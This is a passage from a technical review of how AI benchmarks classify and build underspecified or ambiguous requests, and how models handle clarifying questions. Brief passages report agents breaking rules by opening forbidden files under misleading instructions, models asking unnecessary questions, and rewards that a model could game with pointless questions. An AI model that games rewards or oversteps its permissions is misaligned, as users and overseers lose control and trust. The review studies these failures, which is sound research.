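- If three turns in a row pass without a successful question, the user brings up one of the remaining preferences unprompted.

The third rule is stricter than real conversation, where many people would answer the question about the car with "an automatic, please". It stops an agent from collecting everything with one broad question, but it may also teach a model to go through a checklist of travel preferences one by one.

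The scoring treats preferences as constraints. The cheapest option that satisfies every preference scores 1, other options that satisfy every preference score 0.8, and an option that violates even one scores 0. A flight through Los Angeles therefore scores 0 for a user who prefers to fly direct, however much money it saves. Training on this score doesn't reward a model for learning that users will sometimes trade a preference for something else. To do so, a missed preference would have to lower the score less than a broken rule does, which could be done with unequal weights in a score like M R and colleagues'.

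An agent can also satisfy a preference without discovering it, by covering more possibilities. When agents could suggest several options for each booking instead of one, GPT-4o's average score rose from 0.33 to 0.71, even though the share of preferences it drew out by asking fell from 24.1% to 13.1%.

LHAW has no category for preferences, and Pu and colleagues' paper classifies them inconsistently. The paper describes finding out what people prefer as a common case of ambiguity, but then names UserBench, which tests whether agents can uncover users' preferences, as a benchmark for missing information.

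### Contradictions, false premises and impossible requests

Taxonomies differ on how to classify requests in which something is wrong rather than missing, such as those with contradictory requirements. Contradictory requirements give too much information for any answer to satisfy, whereas missing information leaves several answers possible. A contradictory request could still be called underspecified, because the user has to give up one of the requirements and hasn't indicated which.

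Trinh and colleagues include contradictions alongside missing and ambiguous information. One of their database questions is about statistics for schools in northern California but names schools in the south. Another is about patients who are both middle-aged and geriatric. HumanEvalComm, a set of programming problems described in *ICAE-Bench* (2026), has a category for inconsistent requirements, and so does CLAMBER, a benchmark of ambiguous questions. Tanjim and colleagues place CLAMBER's contradictions under semantic ambiguity. LHAW leaves out conflicting information.

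In HiL-Bench, asking is always the right response to a contradiction, because Trinh and colleagues reject any task in which the agent could find the answer itself. Outside the benchmark, an agent can sometimes resolve a contradiction without asking. If a manager sets a Friday deadline and an hour later writes "make that Thursday", the second message replaces the first.

Contradiction can also be hard to distinguish from ambiguity. One example that Trinh and colleagues label ambiguous describes a form with a default country. It explicitly states both that changes to the default must update the screen and that the program should ignore most later changes. A different annotator might well have called this a contradiction.

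A false premise is a mistaken belief that the user builds into the request. Suppose someone writes, "April has 31 days, so what is the daily rate for a monthly salary of $3,000?" The assistant needs no more information, so it should point out that April has 30 days and answer $100. If it asked how many days April has, the user would probably say 31 again.

Zhao and colleagues therefore separate false premises from missing information. Half of their benchmark, AskBench, has requests with missing details, like the one about the patient with chest pain. In the other half, they keep the original facts and add confident but wrong claims, which the model must identify and correct before it answers. The checklist for this half lists those claims rather than missing details.

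The model cannot correct every error. Wang and colleagues' example of incorrect information is a user who gives the wrong password for a Twitter account. A failed login shows that something is wrong, but only the user knows the right password, so the agent has to ask for it.

An impossible request is one the agent has no means of carrying out. If an assistant has no tool for making phone calls, asking which number to call only delays telling the user that it can't make the call. Wang and colleagues list such requests because people make them, but this is the only type for which the paper does not recommend asking a question.

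Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, group all these problems as situations in which an agent should not act. They list eight, including a missing parameter, an ambiguous action, conflicting constraints, conflicting evidence and insufficient tools. Each test pairs a task that the agent should carry out with a nearly identical one that it should not, and the agent has to get both right. On the second task, either a refusal or a clarifying question counts as correct, so the benchmark can't measure whether a model chooses correctly between them.

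The situations still differ greatly in difficulty. On average across 17 models, agents got both tasks right in 67% of pairs with insufficient tools, but in only 28% of pairs with conflicting evidence. Evidence conflicts when, for example, a document's own details give the version as 2024 but an official register lists 2025.

The disagreement affects training because the model should be rewarded for asking in only some of these categories. If a builder adds impossible requests to a set of requests with missing details and scores them all the same way, the model will learn to question users about problems they can't fix. Impossible requests and most false premises can still be useful in training as cases where asking a question loses points.

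### How researchers drew up the lists

The origin of a taxonomy limits what it can contain. Linguists start from sentences, so the eleven types in Li and colleagues' taxonomy cover phrases such as "the same laptop" but not an output folder that nobody mentioned.

Pu and colleagues started by studying 33 office tasks from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates a software company, and noted which kinds of missing information led agents to fail or to reach different results. This ties the four dimensions to problems that agents actually had. But the tasks were hard even with full instructions, and agents fully completed only 7 of the 33, so some of the failures may have had other causes. The context dimension also has little support from these tasks, because LHAW includes 85 underspecified requests made from 13 of them, and none of those requests has missing context.

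Vijayvargiya and colleagues drew their categories from the notes of experienced programmers, who had already rated how underspecified a set of real bug reports was and written down their reasons. Two of the researchers independently sorted the notes on the first 30 of the 112 reports rated most underspecified, settled their differences, and worked through the rest in batches. They then tried their six categories on 50 further reports and needed no new ones. This is good evidence that the list is complete for bug reports, but little evidence that it covers other kinds of request, since a category such as reproduction steps has no obvious counterpart in booking a hotel.

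Other lists come from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system has to do. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) bases its categories on the principles that a requirement should have one meaning, leave nothing out and be checkable. For AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues combined ideas from this field with Pu and colleagues' taxonomy. Requirements engineers also check whether documents are consistent, which may be why contradictions appear in several programming benchmarks.

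HumanEvalComm and Orchid both contain short programming problems, but their taxonomies draw on different traditions. HumanEvalComm sorts its changes to the problems into inconsistency, ambiguity and incompleteness, as a requirements engineer might. Orchid's categories are lexical ambiguity, syntactic ambiguity, semantic ambiguity and vagueness, so none of them covers a missing requirement.

### One request under three taxonomies

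Suppose a user writes, "Summarize the latest dataset and send it to the team." The user wants no more than one page and doesn't want the assistant to open the folder of salary records, but says neither. The table classifies the four gaps using each paper's definitions, although some placements are debatable.

| What the request leaves open | Pu and colleagues (LHAW) | Huang and colleagues (AM-Bench) | Wang and colleagues (NoisyToolBench) |
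|---|---|---|---|
| Which dataset is the latest | Input | Ambiguous context | Several possible references |
| Which team | Context | Ambiguous context | Several possible references |
| The one-page limit | Constraint | Missing goal | Missing key information, if the tool has a field for length |
| The ban on opening the salary folder | Constraint | Missing constraint | No category |

"Constraint" means different things in the first two taxonomies. In AM-Bench it covers permissions, approvals and things the agent must leave unchanged, while a page limit is part of the description of the finished product. LHAW uses the word for both kinds of requirement, but none of its five subdivisions of constraint covers permissions. "Context" also differs because in AM-Bench it includes the inputs.

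The same phrase, "the latest dataset", can be labeled a missing input, a matter of context or a referential ambiguity, partly because the situations differ. If the assistant can't find where the company keeps its data, it needs a location. If one file is the most recent upload and another covers the most recent month, it needs the office's definition of "latest". If two files arrived on the same morning, the phrase could refer to either, and the assistant has to ask which one.

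Because the labels differ, counts from different papers cannot be added together. Missing information makes up 56.0% of the faults in Wang and colleagues' study, where it reflects what volunteers happened to leave out, and 42.1% of those in HiL-Bench, where annotators inserted faults under a planned mix of types. These figures therefore don't show that the true share is around half. The annotators' choices also varied by field, with contradictions accounting for 31.3% of the faults in HiL-Bench's coding tasks and 13.4% in its database tasks.

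The papers also count different things. Wang and colleagues assign each faulty instruction to one type, so their shares add up to about 100%. Vijayvargiya and colleagues' six percentages add up to 165% because a bug report can lack several kinds of information at once. In one part of LHAW, 100 requests produce 162 entries because 62 of the requests have two details removed. Individual figures can also be unreliable. Vijayvargiya and colleagues' table has error information missing from 65% of reports and expected behaviour from 33%, but their text swaps the two figures.

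*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Martell and colleagues, 2026) obscures which quantity the agent should predict in 51 data-science tasks, and in 61 others it replaces the measure of success with a phrase about "a standard evaluation procedure". It calls both changes ambiguity, although in LHAW's terms the second removes the acceptance criterion and would count as a missing goal. The two sets belong to one benchmark but use different source tasks and scoring, so the paper analyses them separately and does not compare the sizes of the effects. Comparing how common the categories are across papers would first require relabelling the original examples under a single taxonomy and counting them all in the same way.

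## How is a category turned into training tasks?

To make a training task for a category, a builder needs a complete request, a way to weaken it that fits the category, and a record of what the weakening removed. Pu and colleagues describe this process in the most detail. They built LHAW to test agents and leave training to future work, but its output has every part of a training task.

### LHAW's procedure on one task

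In one of LHAW's source tasks, the agent has to use the "unformatted" sheet in respondent_counts.xlsx to create a "formatted" sheet, colour the header cells sky blue (#87CEEB), centre all the values horizontally, and save the file.

First, a language model lists the request's segments, which are short pieces of text that each carry one detail. It labels each segment with a dimension and a subdivision from the taxonomy. Builders can also give the model a record of a successful run so it can check whether the agent used each detail.

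The model then gives each segment two scores, which can be 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality, *c*, is the harm a wrong value would do: 1 means the task fails, 0.5 means the result is worse, and 0 means the difference is cosmetic. Guessability, *g*, is how easily the agent could recover the right value without asking: 0 means it can't, 0.5 means it could find the value by searching, and 1 means the value is obvious. Together they give the segment's priority for removal:

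$$p = c \times (1 - g)$$

The scores in this table are illustrative and follow those definitions.

| Segment | Dimension | *c* | *g* | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new sheet's name, "formatted" | Goal | 1 | 0 | 1 × (1 − 0) = 1 |
| The colour, sky blue (#87CEEB) | Constraint | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5 |
| The file name, respondent_counts.xlsx | Input | 1 | 0.5 | 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5 |

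The instruction to save the file would have a priority of 0. Failing to save would ruin the task, but an agent that edits a file normally saves it anyway, so *g* is 1.

Some of these scores are debatable. An agent that sees a sheet named "unformatted" might well name the new one "formatted", which would raise *g* to 0.5 and halve the priority. The formula is also coarse, since it can only produce 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and it favours some categories. Pu and colleagues set *g* at 0 for an output file's name and 0.5 for an input file's, so the output name gets twice the priority if the two are equally critical. This may be one reason goals are the most common dimension in the finished benchmark.

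Next, a language model removes the chosen segment everywhere it occurs. It can delete the segment or replace it with either something vague or a generic phrase. The colour replacements below come from Pu and colleagues, and the others follow the same pattern.

| Variant | Delete | Make vague | Make generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Create a new sheet | Create a new sheet with the usual name | Create a new sheet with a suitable name |
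| Constraint | Colour the header cells | Colour the header cells a specific shade of blue | Colour the header cells an appropriate colour |
| Input | Use the "unformatted" sheet | Use the "unformatted" sheet in the file | Use the "unformatted" sheet in the relevant spreadsheet |

The model also writes the question the agent should ask, such as "Which colour do you want?", and predicts what will go wrong if the agent doesn't ask. The released benchmark uses only deletion, removing one or two segments at a time. Removing two makes the task harder.

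Finally, agents attempt each weakened request several times. Pu and colleagues call the request outcome-critical if every attempt fails, divergent if some succeed and the results vary, and benign if the agents reliably succeed. Of 233 deletions from 13 office tasks, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 were divergent, 15 were benign, and 18 produced different tasks that the agents could complete as written.

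The trials do not check whether a person would have written the request. When the model deleted "horizontally centered" from the spreadsheet task, it left an instruction to make sure all cell values "are in their cells". An agent trained on many requests like this could learn to look for broken sentences instead of missing details.

### Filling templates from word lists

A template is a sentence with slots that a program fills from lists of words. *Beyond Single Models* (Davila, Colan and Hasegawa, 2025) used templates to test whether language models notice unclear instructions to a robot. All the instructions are about a table with three red, three yellow and three green blocks and a bowl of each colour. The program writes a clear instruction and then swaps one phrase to make an unclear copy.

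| Type | Clear phrase | Unclear replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | two red blocks | a few red blocks |
| Attribute | a red block | a red item, or a crimson block |
| Spatial | on the yellow bowl | near the yellow bowl |

This method lets a builder choose how many examples of each type to produce, up to the number the word lists allow. The clear copy is also useful as a case where the model should act without asking. The two copies differ in one phrase, so a model can't tell them apart by length or topic.

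However, the program doesn't check whether the new phrase is unclear in the scene. "A red item" could be a block or the bowl, but "a crimson block" can only mean a red one, since the other blocks are yellow and green, yet both count as attribute ambiguity. If someone trained a model on these instructions, the model would lose points for correctly treating "crimson" as clear, and it might learn to ask about any unusual word.

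Templates also produce stiff, repetitive sentences, so *ODUTQA-MDC* (2026), a dataset of underspecified questions about tables, uses the model Qwen2.5-72B to reword them. The rewording could restore the missing detail. For example, if a question about pay leaves open whether the user means the "base salary" or "total earnings" column, the model might pick one to make the sentence sound natural. The researchers prevent this by giving the model a list of column names it must not use.

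### Removing a value from a mathematics problem

In a mathematics problem, a builder can prove that a detail is missing. Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, give the example of Janet, who had some eggs and ate one, and ask how many she has now. If *y* is the number she has now, *x*₀ the number she started with and *x*₁ the number she ate, then

$$y = x_0 - x_1, \qquad x_1 = 1$$

and the model can't find *y* without knowing *x*₀. In every incomplete QuestBench problem, one more value is enough to settle the answer, so the degree of the gap, *k*, is 1.

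The researchers started with complete school word problems that each contained an irrelevant detail. Human annotators solved the problems, and the researchers discarded any that the annotators found ambiguous or answered differently from the official answer. The annotators then translated the remaining problems into variables and equations, and a program checked that the equations gave the right answers. Finally, the researchers withheld the irrelevant details and one value that each answer depends on, and the annotators removed them from the text. Discarding the ambiguous problems at the start makes the "missing information" label unusually reliable.

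QuestBench applies the same idea to logic puzzles and to planning problems about stacking blocks. In the planning problems, the researchers withhold a fact about the starting position and check whether the shortest plan depends on it. When it doesn't, the correct response is that no question is needed. Such problems would be valuable in training because they teach a model that some missing details don't matter.

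The model chooses its question from a list, so QuestBench needs no simulated user, and the list gives a measure of difficulty. Suppose there are *N* options, of which *s* are correct, and a guesser tries them in random order. The *s* correct options divide the *N* − *s* wrong ones into *s* + 1 groups of equal average size, and the guesser goes through one group before reaching a correct option. The average number of guesses is therefore

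$$\frac{N-s}{s+1} + 1 = \frac{N+1}{s+1}$$

Janet's problem has three options and one correct answer, which gives 2. The average is 5.0 for the word problems and 18.5 for the planning problems, although both are in the same category. A set of tasks with balanced categories may therefore still be very uneven in difficulty.

Difficulty matters because, under GRPO, a task that the model always solves provides no training signal. By early 2025, the best models chose the right question for more than 90% of QuestBench's word problems, but for fewer than half of its logic and planning problems. Huang and colleagues, who introduced the measure *k*, later withheld several values at once from the mathematics problems in equation form. Recent models still solved nearly all of them, so the researchers wrote a version with more variables and longer chains of equations.

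Small models that have to notice the gap themselves do much worse. In *Beyond Passive Critical Thinking*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) automated the removal of values from problems and trained models on the results. In one problem, a customer buys 16 glasses, every second one at 60% of the full price, but the full price is missing. An untrained model assumed $10 and answered $128. A better model asks for the price, learns that it is $5, and answers $64.

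To make these problems, the model DeepSeek-V3 puts brackets around each key piece of information in a complete problem. A program removes one at random, and the model smooths the wording. Choosing at random avoids a weakness of asking a model to do the whole edit, which is that it tends to make the same kind of change every time. For the test set, DeepSeek-V3 then attempted each problem 16 times, and the researchers discarded the problem in three cases:

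- It answered more than 12 times without asking, which suggests that nothing important was missing.
- It solved the problem after one question more than 12 times, which suggests that the gap was too obvious.
- It never solved the problem, which suggests that the right question was unclear.

This left 1,368 problems, which make up the test set GSM-MC. Janet's problem might not have been among them, because Wang and colleagues list words like "some" as signs that make a gap too easy to spot. They also made a harder set of 1,134 problems with added irrelevant details.

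The training data mixed incomplete problems with complete ones. During reinforcement learning, a correct final answer earned 1 point. Asking a question added 0.5 if the problem was incomplete and subtracted 0.5 if it was complete. The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, with its reasoning mode on.

| Training | Incomplete problems solved | Complete problems solved | Complete problems on which it asked a question |
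|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15% | 87.79% | 0.00% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 44.15% | 86.13% | 0.68% |
| Reinforcement learning | 62.13% | 87.41% | 5.46% |
| Both | 73.98% | 85.75% | 5.91% |

Training with both methods produced a very large gain on incomplete problems and a loss of two percentage points on complete ones. The model asked an unnecessary question about one time in seventeen, and it solved 41.09% of the harder set. Performance also improved on more advanced problems from which other researchers had removed a premise by hand, where the larger Qwen3-8B went from 17.31% to 59.62% after reinforcement learning. These problems belong to the same category as the training data, so the result doesn't show that a model trained on missing values would detect an ambiguous word.

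### Having a language model write the request

A language model can also rewrite an entire request while leaving out chosen content, as Vijayvargiya and colleagues do with bug reports. This works for details spread over several sentences, where deleting a single phrase would leave clues.

Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to draft the variants in AM-Bench and reviewed the drafts themselves. The model had separate instructions for making each kind of information ambiguous and for removing it. To make a goal ambiguous, it made the final action vague, so that the user could want the agent to prepare, preview, recommend or submit something. To remove the goal, it deleted the action and any clue to it.

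Those clues may lie outside the request. If the request omits the user's goal but the only submission tool accepts a single whole number, the agent can guess that the user wants a count. The instructions for AM-Bench therefore tell the model to compare tool names, descriptions, outputs and error messages as well, while LHAW changes only the request.

Even this check can miss leftover clues. In a task about a sales report, the version with ambiguous context omits which data source is authoritative, but the tool that reads the right source still has "primary data" in its name. An agent that noticed the name could choose correctly without asking.

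For *ClarifyMT-Bench*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave several language models a taxonomy and had them write underspecified requests for each category, without needing complete requests to start from. The models also wrote a clarifying question for each request. The researchers added some examples from existing datasets, removed near-duplicates and had people check the rest. One request for lexical ambiguity is "Please tell me about the seal", where "seal" could mean the animal or a stamp.

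A request written this way has no intended task, because no complete version ever existed. To use the seal request in training, a builder would have to decide what the user means. If the user always means the animal, the model can learn to assume so and never ask. The builder therefore needs at least two copies of the task, one for each meaning. In the study that introduced *k*, Huang and colleagues do something similar for missing information by building families of tasks that look the same to the model but have different hidden answers.

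### Why synthetic data has more gaps than ambiguities

A complete request always contains details that a program can delete, and the original request supplies the answer to the clarifying question. Pu and colleagues got about 18 candidates from each office task, but few of them turned into different tasks.

Lexical ambiguity requires a word with two meanings that both fit, and most requests don't contain one. Deletion can expose an ambiguity that is already there. For example, "close the Henderson account by deactivating its login" becomes ambiguous without its last four words. But no deletion from the spreadsheet request would create a lexical or scope ambiguity, so a writer would have to add one:

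- For lexical ambiguity, the writer could replace the instruction about the header cells with "Make the header sky blue". In a spreadsheet, "header" can mean the top row of a table or the text printed at the top of each page.
- For scope ambiguity, the writer could use "Colour every header cell a shade of blue". The cells might all need the same shade, or each might have its own.

The writer then has to keep both readings plausible. The lexical version fails if the spreadsheet has no page header, and the scope version fails if a later sentence mentions "the shade". Much of the generated material may also be unusable. For AmbiEnt, automatic filters discarded most of what the language model wrote, and each finished example still needed far more human work than a deletion.

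Synthetic data therefore tends towards missing information, because it costs less to produce. LHAW has no category for lexical or scope ambiguity, and ClarifyCodeBench also edits its problems only by deletion. The kinds of missing information depend on the source tasks, because a program can't delete a definition of "core staff" from a request that never had one. If a builder keeps everything that deletion produces, the training data may contain thousands of requests with missing file names and none with ambiguous words.

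Quotas can correct this when a model writes the requests. Luo and colleagues kept 85 requests for each of 12 categories, 1,020 in all, so lexical and syntactic ambiguity have as many examples as missing times and places. But a quota's usefulness depends on how the category is defined. Their "scope ambiguity" covers requests such as "Tell me about quantum computing", where the user hasn't said how much to cover. A builder who used that definition but wanted sentences like "every reviewer must check a file" would fill the quota with the wrong kind of request.

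### When the label is wrong

Deleting part of a request can leave one that is complete but different. In an example from Pu and colleagues, "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users" without the ages, and the agent has no reason to ask anything. They used a language model to look for such cases and found the 18 new tasks, about 8% of the deletions.

The check can misclassify requests that leave a choice to the agent, because it counts a request as a new task only if all the attempts reach the same answer. "An appropriate colour" sounds like permission to choose. If one agent picks green and another picks grey, both have arguably done what the request says, but their answers differ and neither is #87CEEB. LHAW would probably classify the request as outcome-critical, and a model trained on it would learn to ask about choices that the user has left to it.

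A vague phrase can also turn missing information into ambiguity. When LHAW's model made the alignment in the spreadsheet task vague, it wrote that the values should be "centered", which could mean horizontally, vertically or both. The version with the alignment deleted gives no alignment to interpret. LHAW labels both variants "constraint" and treats both as missing information, so a builder who wants to compare the two kinds of underspecification would have to relabel the variants.

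One removal can also belong to two categories. The file name respondent_counts.xlsx identifies both where to find the data and where to save the result, so deleting it everywhere removes an input and part of the goal. In AM-Bench, the full version of a meeting-scheduling task forbids the agent to open certain private files and tells it to rely on an authoritative brief. The version with a missing constraint removes the ban and also the reference to the brief, which counts as context. It then tells the agent to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful", which encourages the agent to open the forbidden files. Misleading instructions may therefore partly explain AM-Bench's finding that every completed run with missing constraints broke a rule, at least in tasks with a sentence like this one.

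Human review catches some errors, but agreement between reviewers is moderate at best in the one case with a published figure here. Two annotators independently decided whether to keep or remove a tenth of Luo and colleagues' requests, and they agreed on 86.27%. Since most requests were good enough to keep, they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

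Here *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Luo and colleagues report a kappa of 0.598, which implies that chance alone would produce agreement on about 66% of the requests. The kappa measures agreement only on whether to keep a request, not on which category two people would choose from scratch. Pu and colleagues report no agreement figure for LHAW's labels, which a single model assigned.

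*3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026), which deals with instructions about objects in a room, uses a stricter procedure. All three annotators had to agree on whether an instruction was ambiguous or clear, and a majority vote settled the type of ambiguity. Requiring unanimity makes the first label more reliable but removes the borderline cases that a model most needs to practise on. The majority vote hides overlap between types. "Please handle the larger chair to the left of the table" is unclear about the action, the size and the position, but the dataset records only one of these. The researchers argue that this isn't an error, because the recorded type is present. However, it distorts a quota, because the instruction gives the model practice with three types but counts towards only one.

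Wrong labels do the most damage when they determine the reward. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* adds or subtracts points at the end of an episode depending on whether the dataset labels the request ambiguous. The model therefore loses points for correctly answering a clear request that is mislabeled as ambiguous. Wang and colleagues' extra 0.5 for asking has the same weakness, because a model can earn it with a pointless question when the deleted information was not needed to solve the problem.

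Wang and colleagues tested the value of filtering by training Qwen3-1.7B on an unfiltered dataset of the same size. With reinforcement learning and the reasoning mode on, the model solved 57.09% of incomplete problems without filtering, compared with 62.13% with it, and asked questions on 9.78% of complete problems, compared with 5.46%. With supervised fine-tuning, the drop in incomplete problems solved was much larger, from 44.15% with filtering to 27.20% without it, but the model didn't ask more unnecessary questions. One would expect the rise in unnecessary questions under reinforcement learning if the reward had encouraged them, but the filter also removed problems that were too easy or too hard, so mislabelled tasks may explain only part of the rise.

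## Which ambiguities of wording do models handle worst?

To handle an ambiguous request well, a model has to recognise the ambiguity, decide to ask about it, and ask a question that resolves it. Researchers test recognition by asking the model whether a sentence is ambiguous, the decision by counting how often the model asks about ambiguous requests, and the question by grading it. Scores often combine these abilities, so which category models handle worst depends on what the test measures.

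A model can have one ability without the others. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a model notices that a sentence is ambiguous but asks why the person cried, when the sentence leaves open who cried. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite problem in agents that answer questions by searching the web in many steps. Qwen3.6-Max rarely asked its user anything, yet 94.7% of its questions were accurate, the highest share among eleven models. MiniMax-M2.7 asked about nine times as often and had the lowest share, 78.6%. A model that rarely asks can evidently still ask good questions, though Qwen3.6-Max asked too few for its exact figure to mean much.

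### CLAMBER's eight categories

In *CLAMBER*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024) collected about 12,000 ambiguous and clear requests in eight categories. They tested small open models and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo at the time). The table gives ChatGPT's accuracy at telling ambiguous requests from clear ones when given two worked examples.

| Category | Example | ChatGPT | Calling everything clear |
|---|---|---|---|
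| Unfamiliar | The price of a "Samsung Chromecast" (Chromecast is a Google product) | 60.0% | 50% |
| Contradiction | A puzzle whose examples fit two rules | 38.0% | 50% |
| Lexical | The "source of Nile" (the river's origin or a board game) | 58.8% | 50% |
| Semantic | "When did he land on the moon?" | 50.8% | 50% |
| Whom | Gifts for the user's mother, without her tastes | 68.8% | 80% |
| What | Who played Thanos, without the version | 65.4% | 80% |
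| When | Argentina's World Cup goals, without the year | 65.0% | 80% |
| Where | How to reach New York, without a starting point | 63.1% | 80% |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT did best on the last four categories, but these had 800 clear requests for every 200 ambiguous ones, while the other categories had 200 of each. A program that labeled every request clear would have scored higher than ChatGPT on all four.

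The paper also reports F1, which combines precision (how many of the requests given a label deserve it) and recall (how many of the requests that deserve the label get it). Averaging the F1 for clear requests and the F1 for ambiguous ones makes the imbalance matter less. For clear requests, the program would have a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1. For ambiguous requests its F1 would be 0, so its average would be

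$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 1}{0.8 + 1} + 0\right) = 0.444$$

ChatGPT's averages on the four categories ranged from 0.452 for "where" to 0.575 for "whom". It was somewhat better than the program at detecting missing personal details, but hardly better for missing places and times.

Among the balanced categories, unclear pronouns (the "semantic" category) were the most consistently difficult. All five models scored between 48.5% and 50.8%, no better than chance. Two Llama 2 models scored exactly what they would have by giving the same answer every time.

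ChatGPT scored lowest on contradictions, a misleading name for the category. In one puzzle, "The critic is in the restaurant" is labeled X and "The butterfly is in the river" is labeled Y. The model has to label "The boar is in the theatre". If X means that the sentence mentions a person, the answer is Y, but if X means an indoor location, the answer is X. The puzzle is ambiguous but contains no contradiction. The result also depended on the model, since Llama 2 70B scored 63.3% in this category.

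Zhang and colleagues examined 400 of ChatGPT's unhelpful clarifying questions, 50 from each category. In the last four categories, about half asked about the wrong aspect of the request. In the first four, most either were too general to answer usefully or asked for something the user had already said.

### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested whether models that recognise an ambiguity go on to ask about it. They took 575 ambiguous and 425 clear questions from AmbigQA, a set of factual questions with their possible answers. Ten models answered the questions, and another model checked whether each response contained a clarifying question. In a separate test, the ten models judged whether each question was ambiguous. The table shows results for seven of the ten models when the prompt contained no background passages.

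| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Clear questions judged ambiguous | Difference (points) | Ambiguous questions on which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 4.7 | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 9.1 | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 18.4 | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 23.7 | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 24.4 | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 7.1 | 4.9% |
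| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.5 | 1.9% |

GPT-4.1 recognised three quarters of the ambiguous questions but almost never asked for clarification. It also called about half of the clear questions ambiguous, so the difference between the two rates is a better measure of recognition. By that measure, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were much better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model from CLAMBER, while Qwen2.5-14B could barely tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. The later models improved at recognition without asking much more often. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked the most, but slightly more often on clear questions (5.4%) than on ambiguous ones.

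The models rarely asked for clarification partly because the researchers prompted them to answer directly. The checking model's labels are also inconsistent. It labelled 0.3% of GPT-4.1's responses to ambiguous questions as containing a clarifying question and none as refusals, but only 91.7% as plain answers. Even if every response not labelled a plain answer contained a question, the rate would be only about 8%.

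Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made most models ask for clarification even less often. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so on 4.9% of ambiguous questions without the passages and 2.4% with them. The passages often helped models answer, but couldn't show which reading the user meant. Su and Cardie suspect that models treat a passage as a sign that the question has an answer.

Wu and colleagues also found that models label too many clear sentences as ambiguous. On their Chinese dataset, DeepSeek-R1 classified 65.6% of sentences correctly, while a far smaller classifier trained on the dataset reached 94.7%. It therefore seems possible to train models to recognize ambiguity, although the classifier may have learned quirks of how the annotators wrote the clear versions.

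Su and Cardie also compared the types of ambiguity that models and people named. Their seven types include identity, where several people or things share a name; version, where a work exists in several forms; and scope, which here means level of detail. "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" is ambiguous in scope because it could call for a continent, a front or a single battle. Almost all the models named identity more often than people did, and scope much less often. The comparison covers only ambiguous questions that a model had already recognised, and GPT-5 assigned the types from the models' explanations, so it shows what models notice first but not which types they miss altogether.

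### ClarifyMT-Bench's five dimensions

Luo and colleagues let ten models choose between asking a clarifying question and answering. The models were GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, two versions each of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. Four of the benchmark's five dimensions describe the user's first request, and the table shows how often the models chose to ask.

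| Dimension | Category | Example | Average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | Lexical | "Please tell me about the seal" | 75.5% | 28.2–91.8% |
| Linguistic | Syntactic | 1990s films "starring actors from Canada" | 72.6% | 43.5–100% |
| Linguistic | Semantic | "Is New York the largest city?" | 77.3% | 41.2–97.6% |
| Intent | Goal | "Help me write a report" | 95.7% | 72.9–100% |
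| Intent | Scope | "Tell me about quantum computing" | 54.0% | 16.5–85.9% |
| Intent | Conflict | Summarise a novel "without omitting anything" | 81.7% | 69.4–90.6% |
| Contextual | Entity | "Who is the real Spider-Man?" | 60.0% | 3.5–77.6% |
| Contextual | Place | "Tell me how to reach London" | 64.5% | 60.0–76.5% |
| Contextual | Time | A weather forecast with no date | 81.3% | 72.9–100% |
| Epistemic | Knowledge gap | "You remember the new update, right?" | 95.4% | 69.4–100% |
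| Epistemic | Unfamiliar | The price of a "Samsung Chromecast" | 82.0% | 67.1–94.1% |
| Epistemic | Value | "Recommend a good movie" | 83.1% | 58.8–98.8% |

Every first request in the benchmark is ambiguous, so a model that always asked would score 100%. The scores therefore measure how willing a model is to ask, which may be why the small Qwen-2.5-7B, at 87.4% overall, beat GPT-4.1. The low average for scope is not clearly a fault. Many people who write "Tell me about quantum computing" would be happy with an overview and could then ask for more detail.

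How often models ask about a type of ambiguity does not match how good their questions about it are. GPT-4.1 graded a sample of questions from each category and rated those about concrete gaps, such as unclear goals and missing entities, higher than those about unstated preferences. Models may therefore ask good questions about entities but ask them too rarely. GPT-4.1's grades agreed only moderately with human grades (correlation of 0.658).

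The fifth dimension, interactional ambiguity, concerns the user's reply to a clarifying question. The model should ask again if the reply is vague, off-topic, contradictory or factually wrong, and proceed with the task if the user answers precisely or refuses to answer. On average, the models made the right choice after 83.5% of off-topic replies, 78.9% of contradictory ones, 77.3% of vague ones and 73.3% of wrong ones. They did worse when they should have stopped asking, choosing correctly after 65.8% of precise replies and 44.4% of refusals. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right after 97.4% of contradictory replies but only 14.5% of refusals, which suggests that it asked again almost regardless of the reply.

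Luo and colleagues report that accuracy in most categories drops sharply after the first turn, but the scoring seems to cause much of this drop. Llama-3.1-8B made the right choice on 53.4% of first turns and 71.2% of second turns, but its average in the table of second-turn results by category is 38.0%, the product of the two. The other nine models' averages also match this product to within about a point, so a second turn apparently counts as correct in the table only if the first was too.

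### Vague terms in programming requests

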